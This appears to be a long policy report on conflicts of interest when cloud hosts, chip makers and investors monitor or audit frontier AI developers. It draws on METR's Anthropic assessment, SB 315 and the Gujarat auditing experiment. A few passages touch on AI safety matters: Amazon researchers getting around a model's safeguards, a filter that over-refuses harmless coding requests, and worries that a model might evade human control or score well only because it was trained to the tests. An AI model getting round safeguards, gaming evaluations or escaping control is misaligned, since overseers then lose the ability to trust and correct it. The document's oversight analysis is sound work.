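People also disagree about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that the government's response went far beyond what the report justified. Anthropic and the government investigated for two weeks. They found that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model they tested could write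 exploit code in the one case where Fable had done so, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also rejects more harmless programming requests.

Amazon's case shows that even an investor with billions at stake will sometimes report a developer. It is much weaker evidence that a host will reveal what only a host can see, because Amazon's researchers typed questions into a model that was already on sale and didn't need power readings or network logs.

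### A thin record

There are few other public cases to compare with this one, and their circumstances differ. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor when it warned OpenAI that someone might be copying its models' outputs. The warning protected the value of Microsoft's investment, and Microsoft gave it to the developer rather than a regulator. In the case of the Israeli military's data, Microsoft had a customer to protect but no investment in it, and it disabled services only after The Guardian's report. Nvidia's engineers knew how efficiently DeepSeek was training its models, but Nvidia was selling chips to DeepSeek and had no duty to tell anyone.

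We can't tell from these cases how often suppliers keep quiet. When a supplier notices a problem and does nothing, the public finds out only through a leak, a lawsuit or an official inquiry. Amazon's report became news within two days because it led the government to shut down a popular product. If Google had noticed an undeclared training run in its network logs last year and ignored it, outsiders probably still wouldn't know.

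### Whether suppliers watch better than outsiders

One could argue that suppliers still make better monitors than outsiders despite their conflicts of interest. Many economists who study trade credit similarly think suppliers have an advantage over banks because they learn about borrowers through ordinary business. Cloud companies have skilled security staff and other customers to protect. Amazon sells computing to governments, which might take their business elsewhere if they learned that Amazon had hidden a threat. Suppliers that are rivals also have a reason to test one another's models thoroughly.

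The Fable case supports part of this argument. A person close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected. Amazon then found a way around the safeguards and reported it within two days of the launch. Officials took the finding seriously partly because of its source, which Sacks described as a highly credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted.

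But a rival can report too much as well as too little. The shutdown mostly hurt Anthropic and the users who lost the model, not Amazon. The calculation above includes no penalty for a false or exaggerated alarm, and a supplier that sells a competing product may not face one in practice. Anthropic has since said that it will work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of such flaws, according to Fortune. This would make it easier to tell a serious report from a minor one, although Amazon, Microsoft and Google all hold shares in Anthropic and sell models that compete with its own.

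Concern for reputation also gives suppliers a much stronger reason to report some kinds of information than others. Many companies can test a released model. If five of them each had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding and reporting a flaw, there would be a 67 per cent chance that officials heard about it from at least one. Officials could then ask Amazon what it had known, so Amazon would risk its reputation by keeping quiet.

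Usually only Amazon holds the records of a training run on its machines, so the chance that anyone discovers what it saw there might be only 2 per cent. At that chance, Amazon, with its stake in Anthropic, would benefit financially from reporting only if it expected discovery to cost it more than $390 billion. Even a host without a stake would have to expect a loss of more than $165 billion.

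## How supplier ties affect the independence of safety audits

A regulator that can't count on suppliers to report what they notice could have the developer audited directly. It might ask a supplier to do the audit, since the supplier already has the records. But an outside auditor may also have ties to a supplier, such as holding its shares, running tests on its machines or needing its logs. These ties can bias an audit even if the auditor has never taken money from the developer.

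### Four questions from accounting

Listed companies in the US choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has rules on which accountants are too close to a client. An accountant must be unbiased and must also look unbiased to a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts. The SEC justified the second requirement by pointing out that outsiders can generally judge a state of mind only from external facts.

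To judge those facts, the SEC looks first at whether a relationship or service does any of four things, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists:

1. It gives the accountant and the client a shared interest, or conflicting ones.
2. It leaves the accountant auditing their own work.
3. It makes the accountant act as the client's manager or employee.
4. It makes the accountant an advocate for the client.

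More specific rules follow, but the SEC accepts that it cannot list every relationship that might compromise independence, so an accountant who avoids all the listed ones can still fail to be independent. The SEC (2022) also notes that how the four principles apply may depend on the facts of each case.

### Suppliers as auditors

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations in the first half of the year, and the regulator asks a supplier to confirm this. Here is how each kind of supplier would do on the four questions.

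| Question | Host | Chip maker | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared or conflicting interest? | Yes. The developer pays it, and it may sell rival models | Weak if it sold the chips to a host, strong if it financed them | Yes |
| Auditing its own work? | If its own engineers ran or repaired the job | If its own engineers tuned the job, or its own chips supply the evidence | If it advised on the training plans |
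| Acting as management? | If it has staff on the developer's teams | If it has staff on the developer's teams | If it has a say in the developer's decisions |
| Acting as advocate? | If it resells the developer's models | If it uses the developer's success to sell chips | If it promotes the developer to other investors |

The first question excludes a developer's rivals as well as its allies. Google owns part of Anthropic, but its Gemini models compete with Claude, so its staff would have reasons to be lenient with Anthropic and reasons to be harsh. These might cancel out, but a regulator could not check whether they had.

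The case for choosing a chip maker instead is that it often sells its chips to a host and has no contract with the developer, but this is less true than it used to be. Because of its guarantee on Anthropic's leased equipment, Broadcom has more to lose from bad news about Anthropic than most of Anthropic's shareholders do.

A supplier's independence depends on the claim it is checking. A host that confirms how many accelerators it rented out is relying on its own billing records, which it has good reason to keep accurate. To confirm that nobody could steal the model's weights, it would have to assess its own buildings, staff and perhaps hypervisor. Any weakness it found would be its own failure, and the host would have to report it to the regulator and probably to its other customers.

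The third question can arise with Microsoft, which has shared a safety board with OpenAI. To the extent that such a board helps decide which models to release, its members are doing management's job, and Microsoft could not audit those decisions independently. A joint board isn't an audit, but it may still improve the decisions by bringing in people who don't work for the developer.

Few if any of Anthropic's large suppliers would pass all four questions in the SEC's independence test. But that test is for auditors, who routinely use evidence from sources that would fail it. For example, an accountant checking a company's cash balance writes to its bank. The bank may have lent the company money and may want to keep lending, and it would not be allowed to sign the audit report. Its letter is still good evidence, because the accountant gets it directly, the question has a definite answer, and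 the bank would be in serious trouble if it lied.

A host's count of accelerators is like the letter a bank sends an accountant to confirm a balance. Asking for confirmation works much less well for open questions, such as whether the host saw anything worrying. A host could truthfully say no because it hadn't looked, and the earlier calculation of its stakes showed that it can have a financial reason not to look.

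### What AI rules say about independence

Illinois has the only AI law in the US that requires third-party audits. Under SB 315, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is complying with the law's requirements for its safety framework, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. It must then post a "high-level summary" of the audit report on its website within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

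According to Latham & Watkins, an auditor is independent only if neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other, and the developer doesn't make payment depend on the results. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so they couldn't audit it. Nscale has no reported shares in Anthropic but depends heavily on its business, which is a financial interest in the ordinary sense. The rule can't cover every contract, because then any auditor's fee would disqualify it, and no audit has yet tested which contracts count.

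The test also concerns the developer and the auditor, not the developer's suppliers. An auditor that owned shares in Amazon would not obviously have a financial interest in Anthropic, even though Amazon does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a company's affiliates as those that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Amazon and Google hold nonvoting minority stakes in Anthropic, so they probably wouldn't be its affiliates even if a regulator read the test to include affiliates.

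An indirect interest of this kind is usually small for a person but can be large for an institution. If Amazon were worth $2.5 trillion, its $238.7 billion stake in Anthropic would be just under a tenth of its value. An auditor with $100,000 of Amazon shares would then have an indirect stake of about $9,500 in Anthropic, and a 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would cost them less than $1,000. A foundation that paid for an evaluator's work and held $500 million of Amazon shares would lose nearly $5 million from the same fall.

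*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that individual auditors have "no direct financial stake in the companies they assess". Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, led the work, and staff of two existing evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, contributed to it. The paper recognises that an auditor can also hold a developer's shares indirectly, through an index fund or through "another company that in turn holds equity" in the developer. Amazon and Google are both companies of this kind. The paper proposes that a lead auditor disclose indirect conflicts, but it leaves the detailed standards for such cases to later work.

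Brundage and colleagues would let people who own shares in frontier AI companies work on part of an audit, as long as they disclose their shares and don't lead it. Many of the people who understand frontier models own such shares, and those who have left a private company often can't sell quickly. Excluding all of them might leave too few auditors.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on any single client for much of their income. In other fields, a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees is often considered a threat to its independence, though they doubt that those figures suit an industry with so few frontier developers. Such limits could also miss a problem that suppliers create. Suppose an audit firm earns $20 million a year, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each pay it $1.8 million to assess their own models. Each provides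 9 per cent of the firm's income, which is below both thresholds. But Anthropic and three of its part-owners together provide 36 per cent, and all four might be unhappy with a harsh report on Claude.

This situation is becoming more likely. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement to undergo independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Google, Nvidia and xAI's parent SpaceX also supply computing power or chips to AI developers, and all six signatories will be choosing from the same small group of evaluators.

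Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and still can't find anyone suitable. If a regulator is stricter about supplier ties, developers can use the second exception more easily, because few people qualified to test a frontier model are free of ties to Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia.

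Developers have begun to set their own criteria for evaluator independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating" and rules out financial or operational dependence. Amazon and Google hold equity in Anthropic, which is enough to disqualify them. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, which experts have raised as a concern, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

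### How evaluators come to depend on suppliers

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, has one of the strictest funding policies. Its money comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

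METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of AI companies' models. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with, and says they have provided access and tokens. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest cloud suppliers and shareholders. So when METR assesses Anthropic, it has received help from the developer and from companies that would lose money if Anthropic's reputation suffered.

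How much free tokens affect an evaluator's independence depends on what they are used for. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and free tokens for testing are like the desk a company lends the accountants who audit it. But METR also uses tokens for its own research and engineering, which it might otherwise have to pay for. If an evaluator raised $20 million in donations and used another $5 million of free tokens on its own work, the tokens would make up a fifth of its resources, well above the share of fees that worries accounting regulators. METR discloses that it receives free tokens but doesn't publish their value alongside its funding statement, so outsiders can't calculate this share for METR.

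Evaluators can also depend on suppliers for hosting. METR's Inspect Hawk platform lets evaluation teams run their tests on Amazon's cloud, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. An evaluator that pays the normal price has little reason to please Amazon, since it could rent machines elsewhere. Free cloud credits would give it more reason to, just as free tokens would. Hosting also puts the evaluator's secret test questions on machines owned by Amazon, which has its own models to test, so the evaluator has to trust Amazon not to look at them.

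Two other organisations on Anthropic's list have closer commercial ties to its suppliers. One is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's models. Accenture also sells cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and it owns most of Avanade, which it founded with Microsoft in 2000 to sell services based on Microsoft's products. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture could therefore lose sales if its evaluators persuaded customers that Claude was unsafe. Accounting rules address this kind of conflict by restricting what else an audit firm may sell to its client, and Brundage and colleagues want similarly strict boundaries between auditing and consulting for AI.

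The other is Hugging Face, with which Anthropic is in early discussions. Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD all invested in Hugging Face in 2023, and all four supply Anthropic and have bought or agreed to buy its shares. A rule that only stops evaluators from owning a stake in the developer would miss this conflict, because here the suppliers own a stake in the evaluator. Minority investors don't normally decide what a company publishes, and Hugging Face reported the July break-in before it knew whose models were responsible. But an investor in an evaluator can have more influence than a customer, and the SEC's reasonable investor would want to know about the investment.

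An auditor with no financial ties may still need a supplier's records. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor may have to trust the developer's account of its computing use. At the highest, the auditor should be able to rule out serious deception, including a large model that the developer never mentioned. That requires compute accounting, and the host's logs are the obvious place to start. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

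One proposal is for auditors to assume the worst when a developer refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. This threat wouldn't work on a cloud host. If Amazon were slow to hand over its logs, it would make little sense to mark Anthropic down, and doing so would hurt Amazon only through its shares in Anthropic. Amazon might also have a legitimate reason for the delay, since its confidentiality duties could prevent it from sharing the logs until Anthropic consented.

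An auditor can avoid some of this by relying on hardware. With Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the privacy organisation OpenMined has tested software that lets an evaluator and a developer work together without showing each other their secrets. The software runs in the protected area of Nvidia's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues note that the tests have covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. An auditor who relies on the chip must also trust Nvidia, which owns Anthropic shares.

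### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's 2026 work at Anthropic is the best test so far of how much an outside evaluator can find out and publish. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because faster progress leaves less time to make each model safe. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it analysed internal data that Anthropic provided, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

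METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could access, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in training efficiency, figures for training compute, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents over time. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information.

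METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and it found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from getting faster.

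METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It relied on Anthropic's own figures, which suppliers could have helped to check by confirming how many accelerators each had provided. But supplier records would not have revealed the main finding, because they look the same if Anthropic gets more improvement from the same amount of computation.

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, which they did. Much of that evidence could be read in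 more than one way, so readers who have only the conclusions can't tell whether they would have read it as METR did.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a road map and make the risks worse. The second reason is serious, because METR itself worries that progress is too fast. But the same redactions would also suit a company with something to hide, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind them.

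METR doesn't seem to have softened its conclusions to keep its access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and said that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. METR published all this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

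These are only a few reviews, and the evaluator takes no money from the company. They also show why it can be hard to predict which way a financial interest would push an auditor. News that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast would alarm someone worried about losing control of AI, but it would appeal to someone about to buy the shares, so an employee of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, might have been happy to report it.

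Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA. McCandlish says this further arrangement is separate from the assessment. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what was removed. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

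Even METR may not see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. A supplier whose engineers help to speed up a model can therefore have information that the independent evaluator lacks, but it is not independent enough to vouch for that information. More money or stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not give METR the redacted material, and Amazon would still own shares in the developer however much access it had.

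SB 315 will improve the auditor's access more than the public's. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted material, but no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy of the auditor's report, according to DLA Piper (2026). The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. State officials might therefore read a summary of an audit while the most important evidence stays in the developer's files. METR's readers are in a similar position now.

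### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required its more polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, as reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system.

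In those plants, the researchers and the regulator made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random, so that plants couldn't pick lenient ones, and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated the measurements in the same places at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

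Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. The false readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers to keep their clients out of trouble.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were also more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from having better auditors. The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

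The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got all of them at once. It is still strong evidence that auditors hired and paid by their clients can be very unreliable, and that changing auditors' incentives can make them more honest and improve their clients' behaviour. Under SB 315, the developer still hires and pays the auditor, an arrangement the experiment removed. The ban on paying for results wouldn't have helped much in Gujarat, where the hope of being hired again the next year was enough reason for an auditor to report a low reading. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about AI auditors, and want progress towards other ways of paying them by the end of 2026.

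The Gujarat reforms would not remove supplier ties, though. Suppose ten evaluators could audit Anthropic, and eight of them get free tokens, credits or consulting work from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If a regulator picks one at random and pays it from a central fund, there is still an 80 per cent chance that it depends partly on a company that owns Anthropic shares. Gujarat had enough auditors for its many plants, but a frontier audit may have only a handful of candidates, and those with no ties to anyone may also be the least experienced.

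Repeat checks would also be harder, because a developer under SB 315 has only one audit a year. If inspectors repeat one measurement in five, an auditor who falsifies ten measurements has an 89 per cent chance of being caught at least once. But if the state repeated one audit in five, it would check a particular developer about once every five years, and by then the models in question would be long out of date.

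The inspectors in Gujarat also had something definite to measure, since they could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI safety has no equivalent yet. She points out that developers don't usually make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. High scores on existing tests may only show that training has taught the model to do well on them. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has got ahead of the science.

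If she is right, an auditor's judgement and any bias in it matter more. Two honest engineers measuring a chimney's emissions with the same probe should get nearly the same reading, but two honest evaluators can disagree about the same Anthropic data. If one of them has a grant from Google, nobody can repeat the measurement to find out whether the grant caused the disagreement. Claims about the amount of computing are most like emissions readings, because a second person can recount the accelerators, and a host that misreports the number risks being contradicted by its own electricity bill.

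## Ways to use supplier information while limiting the conflict

Someone else can check a host's count of its accelerators, but under current US law the host mostly decides what to record, whether to look at the records and whom to tell. The arrangements below take some of those decisions away from the host, or change who audits the developer and who pays for the audit.

### Fixed reporting triggers

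A law can specify in advance what a host must report. For example, it might give the host three days to tell a regulator that a customer has passed 10²⁶ operations, or that more than 10,000 accelerators have run in sync for a full day during a customer's declared pause. Failing to report would then be an offence, even if the report could hurt the host's investments. If the law also requires the host to take these measurements, the host can't legally avoid reporting by not measuring.

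US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, however innocent they look. Some customers split large deposits to avoid the reports, so Congress made that a crime. To make similar splitting harder, a reporting trigger for cloud hosts should apply to a customer's total compute use, not to each job.

Recent US bills contain many triggers for oversight, but they apply to developers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Senate bill that would require developers to submit a model for government testing if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*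 (2026).

A host could apply the cost test more easily than a test based on operations, because its bills show hours and prices but not utilisation. At $2 an hour per accelerator, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 120,000 accelerators for 17 days. At the 34 per cent utilisation used earlier, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million hours would have cost less than $6 million, so it would have fallen below this threshold too.

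A fixed trigger also misses any incident its drafters leave out. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill would probably not have covered that break-in. It covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others.

Triggers would add little work for hosts, since they already take most of the readings, but a regulator would need staff to follow up the alarms. The US came closest to trying this with a 2024 proposal to make hosts report foreign customers' large training runs, but the proposal never took effect.

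### Information barriers inside the supplier

An information barrier would let the engineers who run Google's data centres use Anthropic's telemetry to keep the machines working, but would hide it from the teams that build Gemini or manage Google's Anthropic shares. Google would enforce the barrier with separate accounts, logs of who opened which file, and checks when someone moves between teams. A good barrier stops a supplier from using a developer's secrets to compete with that developer, but it doesn't make the data-centre engineers report problems. The chief executive also oversees teams on both sides of the barrier, with the whole company's interests in mind.

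Banks have long used information barriers between departments, because the same bank may lend to a company, advise it and trade its shares. Since 1988 US law has required securities firms to have written policies against the misuse of inside information. Economists have found mixed evidence of leaks. Acharya and Johnson (2007), in *Insider Trading in Credit Derivatives*, studied contracts that pay out if a company defaults. Prices of these contracts tended to move before bad news became public, especially for companies that borrowed from more banks, which suggests that lenders' private knowledge was reaching traders. Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information Flows Within Financial Conglomerates*, found that mutual funds bought more shares in companies that had just borrowed from a bank in the same group, and profited from it. But Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side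 of Financial Markets*, found little sign in brokers' trading records that investment banks' clients traded on leaks from the banks' other business.

These economists could look for leaks only because trades leave public prices and records. If someone on Google's cloud team told a Gemini researcher over lunch that Anthropic had started a huge training run, no price would move. An information barrier at a cloud host would therefore be harder to police than one at a bank, and bank barriers seem to leak at least sometimes.

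A barrier between two parts of a company can also fail if employees on one side are paid according to how well the other side does. In 2003 ten Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion after regulators found that investment bankers had influenced the firms' supposedly independent research. The settlement cut the link between analysts' pay and investment-banking revenue. A similar rule would be hard to apply at Amazon, which pays many engineers partly in Amazon shares that are worth more when Anthropic does well. Suppliers disclose little about their current barriers.

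### Logs that a neutral body holds

A host with the only copy of its logs can delete them on schedule or take months to hand them over. It could instead send a copy to a neutral body every day. An auditor with a valid appointment could then open the logs without asking the host or the developer. The developer would consent in advance, in its hosting contract.

The host could no longer delay an audit or alter its records afterwards. It could still make false records on the day, but it would have to do so before knowing which days an auditor would ask about.

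Storing the records would be cheap, since ten readings a minute from each of Colossus 1's 220,000 GPUs, at four bytes a reading, come to about 13 gigabytes a day. Guarding them would cost far more, because spies would want a file that showed when every frontier developer was training.

Financial regulators tried something similar after the 2008 crisis, when the US and the EU required firms to report derivatives trades to central repositories that regulators can search. In the early years regulators struggled to add up the reports, partly because firms filled them in differently. Hosts would therefore need a common format from the start. One of the biggest repositories belongs to DTCC, a company owned by its users, mostly banks and brokers. If Amazon, Google and Anthropic owned the body that kept their logs, they would be choosing their own record keeper.

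### Totals that the hardware signs

Hardware could count a developer's operations without relying on the host. Each chip would sign a count of the operations it had performed, a program in a protected area would add up the counts, and the auditor would receive a signed total without seeing any code or data. A host that owned shares in the developer could not then change the total in the developer's favor.

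Engineers could put such a meter in several places. Baker and colleagues think features built into the chip would reveal the most, but they rate the security problems as severe, partly because the inspecting side may not trust the chip's manufacturer. Engineers could also add devices that intercept the traffic between chips, or sensors that measure power, to existing machines. The strongest versions of the traffic device need redesigned hardware around the chip, and the sensors need a separate trusted cluster to analyse their readings. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside the chip that can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip can communicate with. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year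 later Baker and colleagues wrote that many such technologies still needed building or stress-testing.

The auditor would still have to trust the chip maker, and signed totals would cover only the chips that report. If 90,000 chips signed a total and another 10,000 in the same building did not report, the total would be wrong even though every signature was genuine. The auditor therefore needs a complete list of chips, from the host's purchase records or an inspection.

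### Cross-checks between hosts and developer

An auditor can also collect figures from several parties that don't see one another's answers. If a developer says it used 160,000 accelerators in March and its hosts' figures add up to 200,000, at least one of the figures is wrong. To hide a discrepancy like this, a lenient host would have to match the developer's figure exactly, which is hard unless the two agree on it beforehand.

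Tax collectors use this method at scale. The US Internal Revenue Service's tax gap study for 2014 to 2016 estimated that people misreported about 6 per cent of income such as interest and dividends, which banks and companies also report to the IRS, and 55 per cent of income that hardly anyone else reports. People with interest income may differ in other ways from people with cash businesses, but the size of the gap suggests that knowing someone else will report the same income makes people report it more accurately.

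Cross-checks work poorly if the sources aren't independent. Three independent checks that each miss a false statement 30 per cent of the time would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. If all three rely on the same host's switches, the chance that they all miss it is closer to 30 per cent. The auditor also has to reconcile definitions, since a host may count machines under repair and a developer may not. This takes most of the effort. METR did not try cross-checking in its assessment of Anthropic.

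### Disclosure of supplier stakes

Every audit report could list each supplier's stake in the developer, what the developer has promised to spend with it, and anything the supplier gives the auditor. For METR's work on Anthropic, the list would include Amazon's stake and the value of METR's free tokens. The developer, its suppliers and the auditor could each fill in their own part of the list, which would expose ties that only one side had mentioned. Compiling it would take a few days' work.

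Disclosure doesn't remove any conflict, and it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate came out high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they gave even higher figures, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough. The result may not fully apply to professional auditors, who have reputations to protect, unlike the student advisers. Even so, a reader who learned that an evaluator received $5 million in Amazon credits would not know how much to adjust its conclusions. The list is more useful to whoever appoints the auditor than to readers of the finished report.

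### Auditors from a common pool

The developer could also lose the power to choose and pay its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms, assign them to audits and pay them from an industry fee. The paper favours private auditors under government oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

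As in the Gujarat experiment, companies would no longer pick or pay their own auditors. A clearinghouse could also deal with supplier ties by excluding any auditor linked to Google or Amazon before drawing a name for Anthropic, though that might leave very few names. The proposed fee is opt-in, so a developer that expected an unfavourable audit could stay out unless a law or its customers made membership worthwhile.

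For now, American policy leaves the choice with the companies. The six companies that signed the White House agreement on evaluations have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Evaluators have less power than the companies they assess, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would make evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent, severe risk within 72 hours, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. As under the Illinois law, developers could pay the evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result, so evaluators would still hope to be rehired.

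### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would have public employees do the auditor's work. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. The outline includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and would let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could block a model that looked unacceptably dangerous. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations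 instead.

A government evaluator doesn't need free tokens and, if the usual ethics rules apply, owns no Amazon shares. The draft could also give supplier records a clear use, because it would let the government's AI testing centre limit the growth of models' capabilities or of the inputs used to develop them. Computing power is the input that hosts measure best, so if the centre capped a developer's training compute, the compute totals recorded by the developer's hosts would show whether it had kept to the cap. An evaluator working at Anthropic would see only Anthropic's account of its computing, and would need a separate right to ask Google for the matching records.

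Government evaluators would have their own conflicts of interest. The US testing centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, and critics fear that officials might soften findings to suit the industry. The administration also wants the US to lead in AI, which gives it a reason to dislike bad news about American developers.

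Another weakness is that most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, companies might not have to admit the evaluators until September 2028.

METR's six staff at Anthropic are the closest thing to a trial, though they work for a non-profit and Anthropic let them in voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for laws that would embed independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Embedded evaluators could check whether a developer was observing the wait by looking at which model its staff were using, which a host could not do.

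### A declared pause from end to end

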